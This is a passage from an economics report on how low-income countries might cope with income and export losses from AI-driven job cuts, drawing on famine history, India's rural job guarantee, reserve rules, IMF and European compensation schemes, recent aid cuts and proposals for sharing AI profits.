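| Choosing at random | 21% |
| Phone records | 32% |
| List of possessions | 52% |

Phone records are cheaper to collect than information from home visits. But even if the records were free, using them would direct more money to the poor only if visits took up more than about 38 percent of the budget. Researchers could not match about 6 percent of households to a phone record, and only 45 percent of households thought the phone method was fair.

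Phone records could be even less reliable after mass layoffs. A laid-off clerk may keep the same phone and call the same people for months after her salary stops, so a model trained on older data could still classify her as well off.

### Malawi's empty grain reserve

In 2000 Malawi had about 165,000 tonnes of maize in its public reserve, some of it bought with borrowed money. The IMF and other donors advised the government to keep only 30,000 to 60,000 tonnes, because maize is expensive to store and the reserve agency was in debt. The agency sold almost all of the reserve. The 2001 harvest was about a third smaller than the previous year's, but officials and donors overestimated how much cassava and sweet potato people could eat instead.

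Some traders with political connections had bought maize from the reserve and held it until the price rose. In some markets the price went from about 5 kwacha a kilogram to 40, so a labourer whose wage stayed the same could buy only an eighth as much. Replacement imports arrived slowly, and estimates of deaths in early 2002 range from several hundred to several thousand. Selling some of the maize was reasonable, but Malawi needed enough in store to last until imports arrived.

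### Do democracy and a free press prevent famine?

Malawi had held free elections since 1994 and had independent newspapers, so its famine seems to contradict Sen's well-known claim that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Rulers seldom go hungry themselves, but he argues that those who face voters and journalists can lose office if they let people starve. Governments also learn from newspapers about hunger that local officials may prefer to hide.

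Dreze and Sen argue that India needed political pressure as well as good relief plans to prevent famine. British India already had detailed rules for responding to famine, but officials never invoked them in Bengal in 1943. In Maharashtra, by contrast, members of the state legislature asked 696 questions about the drought in 1973 alone, and 1.5 million labourers on relief works went on strike for higher pay and won. One labourer said that officials "would let us die if they thought we would not make a noise". China had no free press or opposition during its famine of 1959–61, and the government concealed the disaster while 15 to 30 million people died.

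In 2002 the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested the idea in 16 Indian states, with data from 1958 to 1992. They found that state governments distributed more food after poor harvests, and spent more on relief after floods, where newspaper circulation was higher and elections were more competitive. Newspapers in local languages had the strongest effect. The study did not measure deaths. Newspapers may also sell better in states that are well governed for other reasons, although Besley and Burgess tried to allow for this.

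Niger is another difficult case for Sen. It had an elected government and some independent newspapers in 2005, when high food prices and a poor harvest left many children severely malnourished. The government was slow to hand out free food, and the president denied that there was a famine.

Sen's defenders can reply that Malawi and Niger were weak democracies, or that too few people died for these to count as substantial famines. Both points have some merit, but his claim cannot be tested if every failure is blamed on imperfect democracy. Ravallion also notes that the link between democracy and fewer famines in Africa since about 1980 rests on very few cases, because only two or three sub-Saharan countries were democracies before 1990. Elections and a free press probably make relief faster and more generous but do not guarantee it.

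These measures are also less effective against hunger that worsens slowly. India has prevented major famines since independence but has done much less well against everyday malnutrition, which attracts less attention. If AI caused sudden layoffs in a capital city, dismissed office workers could protest where journalists and ministers would notice, but their former cooks and drivers, or relatives in distant villages, might find it much harder to get help.

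### India's new job guarantee

The world's best-known public works guarantee is India's, created by a 2005 law under which every rural household could claim up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Households that took part averaged 43 days in the fiscal year to March 2026, the lowest in a decade, according to The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026). Some may not have wanted 100 days, so the gap does not measure unmet demand exactly.

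A law passed in 2025 replaced the scheme on 1 July 2026 and raised the guarantee to 125 days. But People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* explains that the central government now allocates a set amount to each state instead of funding work according to demand. A state that wants to provide more work must pay for the extra itself. Work also stops for 60 days a year around the busy farming season, and workers must pass an electronic identity check, according to Outlook India's *What VB-G RAM G Changes For Rural Workers*.

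Suppose a state's fixed allocation covers 100 million days of work. If 2 million households apply, each can have 50 days. If job losses double the number of applicants, each can have only 25 days unless the state finds more money, probably while its tax revenue is falling.

Most states now have to pay 40 percent of the scheme's costs. Planned spending for the nine months to March 2027 is 1.51 trillion rupees, of which the central government will pay 957 billion and the states about 550 billion. Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, gives a lower figure of 353 billion for the states, which is still four times what they paid before.

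The amount of work provided through rural public works fell by half in July 2026, according to Moneycontrol Hindi (2026). Officials blamed the farming pause, delays in switching to the new scheme and fewer workers migrating from states such as Bihar and West Bengal. One month of data is too little to judge the new law. Even if well funded, the scheme would cover only rural households, so a dismissed programmer in Bangalore could not claim work under it.

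### Who has protection now

Three out of four people in low-income countries would receive no benefit if they lost their jobs, according to the World Bank. In low- and middle-income countries, 1.6 billion workers have no social protection, and another 400 million would receive too little to keep them out of poverty. Low-income countries spend 1.6 percent of GDP on social protection, compared with 6.4 percent in upper-middle-income countries.

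The World Bank thinks governments could pay for better coverage partly by cutting subsidies for fuel, farming and fishing, which it puts at 8 percent of world GDP. Most of that total is the estimated value of pollution and other damage that users do not pay for, so governments would have much less cash to redirect. Cutting fuel subsidies would also make it more expensive to take food to market.

Most protection for workers also depends on having a formal job. The World Bank recommends accounts that people keep when they change employers or become self-employed. Rwanda's EjoHeza savings scheme, which people can join by phone and pay into irregularly, reached 3 million savers in five years. These accounts suit people who move between jobs, but they offer little protection to a street seller who has nothing left to save. Chile combines individual unemployment accounts with a shared fund, which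 can help people whose own savings run out.

### A loss that is urban and permanent

Most of these programmes were designed for rural people whose incomes would recover with the next good harvest. Early losses from AI may instead fall on salaried workers in cities, and their jobs may never return.

Relief work would suit low-paid city workers better than office workers. A cook who used to earn $100 a month might take a relief job at $70, but a clerk who earned $600 would probably spend her savings and look for office work first. By the time she applied for relief work, she might have sold her furniture and fallen behind with the rent. City governments would also need to find useful work for clerks, such as helping in clinics or keeping public records, although AI may be able to do some of the record-keeping.

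Cash payments by phone could reach both women quickly if the government already had a way to identify them. The World Bank suggests starting payments automatically when warning signs appear, such as a sharp rise in unemployment claims in one occupation. But such a rise might never appear in countries where few people can claim unemployment benefit. Job advertisements and the number of graduates hired would give an earlier warning.

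The World Bank also wants AI-related support to end after a set period or shrink as people find better work, so that it does not discourage work. This is sensible if new jobs appear. If they do not, a family that loses its grant after a year is no better off than one that never had it, except that it may have kept its savings and tools.

Permanent support for the poorest may cost less than replacing lost salaries. In the invented town where 200 office workers lost their jobs, the average informal worker was left with about $82.50 a month, $2.50 less than a family needed. Paying that difference to all 4,200 informal workers would cost about $10,500 a month, less than a tenth of the $120,000 that employers saved on wages. Families that lost more than the average would need more, and the former clerks would still be far poorer than before. If most of the savings went to foreign clients and AI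 companies, the town would have little to tax.

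## Reserves, emergency loans and aid

Cash grants help families buy food only if shops can restock, and restocking imported food requires foreign exchange. When exports or remittances fall, a government can maintain imports for a while by spending its reserves or savings, borrowing, asking for aid or paying its creditors less. These options differ greatly in how fast they work and which governments can use them, and nearly all are better suited to temporary losses than to lasting ones.

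### Reserves and their cost

A central bank can sell its reserves to importers the same day, without asking anyone's permission. How much it should hold is harder to say. The oldest rule is enough for three months of imports. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans, many economists preferred enough to repay all foreign debt due within a year. The IMF has a broader formula for middle-income countries. If the exchange rate floats,

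*reserves needed = 5% of exports + 5% of cash and bank deposits + 30% of short-term foreign debt + 15% of other foreign liabilities*

Each term stands for dollars a country could lose in a crisis because sales fall, residents move savings abroad, or foreign lenders and investors want their money back. For a country with a fixed exchange rate, the percentages are 10, 10, 30 and 20.

A hypothetical country imports $12 billion a year, exports $8 billion, and has $20 billion in cash and deposits, $5 billion of short-term debt and $10 billion of other liabilities. It needs $3 billion in reserves under the import rule, $5 billion under the debt rule and $4.4 billion under the IMF formula, or $6.3 billion if its exchange rate is fixed. The IMF formula leaves out remittances, so a country like Tajikistan, which earns far more from migrants than from exports, can look safer than it is.

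Reserves are also expensive to hold. Central banks keep them in safe assets such as American government bonds, which earn less than a poorer country pays on its own debt. If the gap is 4 percentage points, holding $5 billion costs $200 million a year. The economist Dani Rodrik estimated in 2006 that developing countries were losing close to 1 percent of GDP a year in this way.

### Savings from copper and diamonds

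Some governments also save part of their income from minerals. Chile set up a copper stabilisation fund in the 1980s. Since 2001 the government has planned its spending as if copper sold at its expected long-run price, which an independent panel estimates. It saves the extra revenue when copper is expensive and draws on its savings when copper is cheap. A new fund replaced the original in 2007. It held about $20 billion at the end of 2008, and the government withdrew more than $9 billion in 2009 to support the economy through the global financial crisis. If the panel decided that copper had become permanently cheaper, it would lower its estimate, and the government would have to plan to spend less.

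Botswana has invested part of its diamond earnings abroad through the Pula Fund since the 1990s. When diamond sales collapsed in 2009, the government spent some of its savings and borrowed $1.5 billion from the African Development Bank, and sales soon recovered. The slump that began in 2023 has been worse, partly because laboratories can now make diamonds cheaply. Sales by Debswana, the country's main diamond company, fell by about half in 2024, and the central bank's reserves fell by about a quarter. In August 2025 the president declared a public health emergency because hospitals were running out of medicines. Cuts in American health aid and problems in buying medicines contributed to the shortage. Botswana's savings were meant to cover bad years, but diamond-making technology developed abroad may have reduced its income permanently.

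Such a fund would be difficult to build from services exports. A government that owns a copper mine receives much of the profit directly, but call centres belong to private companies, many of which get tax breaks. The Philippine government could save only what it collected from the industry in tax.

### Compensation for lost export earnings

Since the 1960s, the IMF and European governments have created several schemes to replace lost export earnings or pay for food imports.

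| Scheme | What had to happen | Form of help | Did services exports or remittances count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF compensatory financing, 1963–2009 | Export earnings fell below a five-year trend for reasons largely outside the government's control | Loan | Tourism and remittances from 1979, all services from 1990 |
| STABEX, 1975–2000 | Earnings from a farm product sold to Europe fell below their average over the previous four years | Mostly grants | No |
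| FLEX, from 2000 | Goods exports fell by 10 percent, or 2 percent in the most vulnerable countries, and the budget deficit worsened | Grant | No |
| IMF food shock window, 2022–24 | Acute hunger, expensive grain or fertiliser imports, or lost grain exports left a country urgently short of foreign exchange | Loan | Only if the loss contributed to acute hunger during the food crisis |

The IMF's compensatory loans let a country keep importing until its exports recovered and it could repay. *Compensatory Finance* (Hewitt, 2007) reports that for the first twenty years, countries could borrow up to half of their quota in return for little more than a promise to cooperate with the IMF. A member's quota is its share of the IMF's capital and determines how much it can borrow. The loans peaked at $2.3 billion in 1983 and made up more than a quarter of all IMF credit between 1976 and 1985, according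 to *The Stabilizing Role of the Compensatory Financing Facility* (1988).

To calculate the shortfall, the IMF compared a year's earnings, *E₀*, with the geometric average of five years centred on it:

*shortfall = ⁵√(E₋₂ × E₋₁ × E₀ × E₁ × E₂) − E₀*

The last two years have to be forecasts. With invented earnings, the formula gives very different results for different kinds of loss.

| | Two years before | Year before | Year of the claim | Year after | Two years after | Trend | Shortfall |
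|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief dip | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 23 |
| Permanent drop | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 11 |
| Steady decline | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 79 | None |

A country with a permanent drop in earnings could claim 11 in the first year, 5 in the second and nothing after that. A country whose earnings fell by 10 every year could never claim. So although the scheme covered services, it would not have helped a country whose call-centre exports were gradually eroded by AI. The IMF also subtracted gains in other exports, so a country whose electronics sales were growing could claim less for its lost services.

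The scheme declined as its conditions became stricter. From 1983, borrowers had to receive an IMF mission and accept the policies it recommended, which delayed the money. The IMF made 45 of these loans to 28 countries between 1989 and 1999, all to countries that had balance-of-payments problems besides the temporary loss. In 2000 it ruled that a country with such problems could borrow only as part of a full IMF programme. Countries without them could usually borrow elsewhere.

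No country used the IMF's Compensatory Financing Facility after August 1999. The IMF's *Review of the Compensatory Financing Facility* (2004) reports that 19 countries lost large amounts of export income, mainly from tourism, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They managed with their own reserves and other loans. Falls in remittances were among the causes of only three of the 42 drawings the review lists for 1990 to 2003.

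### STABEX and its successors

STABEX was the European Community's scheme for its partners in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific, most of them former colonies. Its budget grew from 375 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for its first five years to 1.8 billion for its last five. At first, governments received the money with almost no conditions. Hewitt cites rough figures suggesting that about a quarter reached the producers of the affected crops, while more than a third went through state marketing boards.

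Much of the STABEX money also arrived late, sometimes after prices had recovered. But Aiello (1999), in *The Stabilisation of LDCs' Export Earnings*, found that STABEX helped the sectors that had lost income, and he found no conclusive evidence that late payments made it less effective. Hewitt's more serious objection is that European officials did not distinguish a bad year from a lasting decline. The Comoros received payments every year while its economy shrank, and had little reason to develop other exports. European governments turned against the scheme in the 1990s and replaced it with FLEX.

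FLEX was slower and much smaller. In 2004 it paid only €10.6 million of the €193.6 million for which countries could have qualified, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2007)337* (2007). *Study on shock absorbing schemes in ACP countries* (te Velde, Griffith Jones and colleagues, 2011) found that payments arrived on average about four years after the loss. A temporary version created in 2009, V-FLEX, was much faster because officials used forecasts of each government's budget gap instead of waiting for trade statistics. A similar scheme could help a government whose tax revenue fell along with services exports or remittances, even though the fall in exports or remittances would not itself trigger payment.

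### The food shock window

World food prices peaked in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The IMF opened its food shock window at the end of September and approved the first loan a week later. Countries could borrow up to half their quota. If they applied because of expensive grain or fertiliser, the extra cost had to be at least 0.3 percent of GDP over a year.

The IMF identified 50 countries as particularly affected, but only six used the window, borrowing $1.8 billion in total. Ukraine received almost three-quarters of this. Malawi got about $90 million, roughly one year's loss in the small scenario described earlier. The IMF's *Review of Experience with the Food Shock Window* (2023) attributes the low number mainly to 21 of the affected countries having regular IMF programmes, which offer more money over several years but with more conditions. Others had no urgent shortage of foreign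 exchange, and some could not borrow because of problems such as unsustainable debt.

The IMF makes emergency loans to countries with urgent shortages of foreign exchange, and a country whose services exports or remittances collapsed could qualify. But the borrower must be able to repay, and low-income countries cannot use these loans if the main cause of the shortage is a withdrawal of aid. A low-income country that lost aid and export earnings in the same year might have to show that the loss of export earnings was larger.

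### Borrowing when income may not return

Suppose a country that normally imports $12 billion of goods a year loses $2 billion of its earnings. It borrows the missing $2 billion each year for three years at 5 percent interest, then repays about $1.5 billion a year for five years.

| Imports the country can afford each year, billions of dollars | Years 1–3 | Years 4–8 if earnings recover | Years 4–8 if they do not |
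|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| With a loan | 12 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| With a grant | 12 | 12 | 10 |

If earnings recover, the loan spreads a deep cut in imports over a longer period. Otherwise, it postpones the cut and makes it deeper. Even then, borrowing can be worthwhile if the country uses the three years to build new exports rather than wait for the old ones to return.

Repayments also hurt businesses that import nothing. In an earlier example based on *Burning the Bridge*, payments to foreign AI suppliers reduced domestic spending from $250 billion to $227 billion. By the same equations, a foreign grant of $10 billion a year would restore spending to $250 billion, because people would spend much of the money again on local services. Repaying foreign creditors $10 billion a year would instead reduce spending to about $205 billion.

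Lenders seldom know whether the loss they are financing is temporary or permanent. Cashin, Liang and McDermott (1999) studied the prices of 44 commodities in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Last Too Long for Stabilization Schemes to Work?* Price shocks lasted less than five years on average for only 17 of them, and were permanent for 10. A lender financing a loss caused by AI would have even less past data to judge from.

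### Food aid and debt relief

Food aid brings in grain without using the country's dollars, but shipping it from a distant donor can take months. Erin Lentz, Simone Passarelli and Christopher Barrett found in 2013 that buying food nearer to the people who needed it, or giving them cash or vouchers, saved nearly 14 weeks compared with shipping it from the United States. Donors also set their budgets in money, so they can buy less grain when prices rise. Food aid fell to its lowest level in decades in 2007, as a world food crisis was beginning.

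Debt relief frees only the dollars that a country would otherwise have paid. Malawi's payments due in 2025 were nearly six times what it had paid the year before, so cancelling them all might have freed much less than the full amount. In 2020 and 2021, the governments of large economies let 48 poorer countries postpone about $13 billion of payments. Postponement was quick, but the countries still owed the money. Cancelling debt takes longer. Zambia stopped paying its foreign bonds in November 2020 and did not complete a deal with its bondholders until 2024.

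### When exporters keep their grain

A country with enough dollars can still run short of food if exporters refuse to sell. Late in 2007 India restricted exports of non-basmati rice to protect its own consumers, and Vietnam and other exporters followed. Importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy what was left. The price of Thai rice rose from about $330 a tonne to around $1,000 by the spring of 2008, although the world harvest was good.

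The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments trying to shield their own consumers caused about 45 percent of the rise in the world rice price between 2006 and 2008, and about 30 percent of the rise in the wheat price. Their figures cover both importers that cut tariffs, which increased demand on the world market, and exporters that restricted sales, which reduced supply. If the price of rice rose from $300 to $900, for example, the 45 percent estimate implies that it would have reached only $630 without these policies.

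India kept its own rice prices fairly stable, which helped its poor families but hurt people in importing countries. Bangladesh had relied on Indian rice after the floods of 1998, but could not buy it freely after a cyclone in November 2007. The panic eased in May 2008, when Japan announced that it would sell rice from its stocks, and prices began to fall before Japan shipped any.

If AI reduced incomes in many countries at once, people might buy less grain, and exporters would have less reason to restrict sales. The danger would be greater if the loss of income coincided with a poor harvest or a rise in fuel and fertiliser prices, because importing countries would have fewer dollars just when exporters were restricting sales.

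### Aid in 2025 and 2026

Aid from rich countries fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, according to the OECD (2026), which keeps the official figures. This was the largest fall on record. RTÉ's *International development aid fell by a quarter in 2025* (2026) attributes three-quarters of the fall to the United States, which cancelled most programmes of its aid agency, USAID, and then closed it. The OECD projected another fall of 5.8 percent in 2026.

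The cuts fell heavily on organisations that deliver emergency relief. The OECD reports that core funding for the UN system fell by 27 percent, while support for the World Bank rose by 6.4 percent. The World Bank mostly finances governments, so its larger budget is a poor substitute for food deliveries where a government has collapsed or is at war.

The World Food Programme expected about $6.4 billion in funding in 2025, down from almost $10 billion in 2024. In October 2026 it announced that it would stop helping half a million people in Gaza for lack of money (Ruthven, 2026, *World Food Programme to cut aid to half a million people*). It also halved the number of people it helps in the West Bank, where it says needs have more than doubled since 2023. The United States, which gave about $4.5 billion in 2024, has resumed some support, contributing $800 million in 2026.

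The World Food Programme (2026) plans to help 91 million people in 2027 at a cost of just over $12 billion, or about $130 per person. The total is nearly twice what the agency expected to receive in 2025. Even if donors paid for the whole plan, it would reach only about a third as many people as were acutely food insecure in 2025.

Researchers disagree about how many people the American cuts will kill. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2025 that USAID had prevented about 92 million deaths over 21 years, and that deep cuts could cause 14 million more deaths by 2030 (range 8 to 20 million). Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, added up estimates for individual programmes and concluded that American aid was saving about 3.3 million lives a year. The *Lancet* figure of 92 million works out at about 4.4 million a year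 for USAID alone.

Critics object that countries which received more money from USAID often received more from other donors too, so the *Lancet* study may credit USAID with lives that others saved. The forecast also depends on how much of the lost money Congress, other donors and the countries themselves replace. The American government denies that its cuts have caused deaths on this scale. The forecasts will be hard to check because the United States also stopped funding the household surveys that researchers use to measure child deaths in many poorer countries. The cuts have very probably caused many deaths, since they interrupted treatment for HIV and malnutrition, but the figure of 14 million is one model's estimate rather than a count.

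Aid is an unreliable buffer even in ordinary times. Most of the studies reviewed in *Aid Volatility* (2003) found that countries tend to receive more aid when their economies are growing. Disruption from AI could make aid less reliable if donor governments had to support their own unemployed citizens first.

### Sharing the profits of AI

If AI companies became extremely profitable, part of their profits could replace some of the income that poorer countries lose. Ellmers (2026) argues in *While Official Development Assistance collapses, work on alternatives is too slow* that governments are moving too slowly on new sources of money in general.

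The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away a growing share of its profits if they became very large relative to the world economy. In one of their examples, it would give away none of its profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent of output, and half of anything above that.

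With world output of $120 trillion, a company that had signed the promise and made $300 billion a year would give $1.8 billion. One that made $2 trillion would give about $171 billion, nearly as much as all the aid rich countries gave in 2025. Companies may be more willing to sign while such profits are unlikely, because the promise then costs them little. But no leading AI company is known to have signed one. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which received about a quarter of the company in 2025 but does not have to spend the money in countries that lose work to AI.

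Payments under the clause might also come too late or not at all. A call centre can lose its contracts years before any AI company makes $300 billion. If competition keeps AI prices low, the savings go to clients and no AI company earns a windfall.

International funds have so far depended on voluntary contributions. In 2025 the UN secretary-general proposed a global fund for AI with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion, but it would pay for computing power, data and training, not food imports. National taxes earmarked for an international purpose have a better record. A levy on airline tickets that France introduced in 2006 provided much of the early money for Unitaid, an agency that improves access to medicines.

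Several countries already tax foreign digital companies. Kenya's tax comes to about 3 percent of a company's sales there, so $100 million of AI subscriptions would bring in about $3 million. A treaty negotiated through the OECD would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals wherever their customers are, but it has not taken effect and the United States has rejected it. UN members are negotiating a separate tax convention, due in 2027, with rules on services sold across borders, but the United States has withdrawn from those talks.

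The revenue from all of these taxes goes to the country where the customer is. They could help Brazil if its accounting firms bought foreign AI agents. But when an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the sale takes place in the United States, and the Philippines has nothing to tax. It would receive a share of the profits only if the AI company or the American government agreed to send it one.
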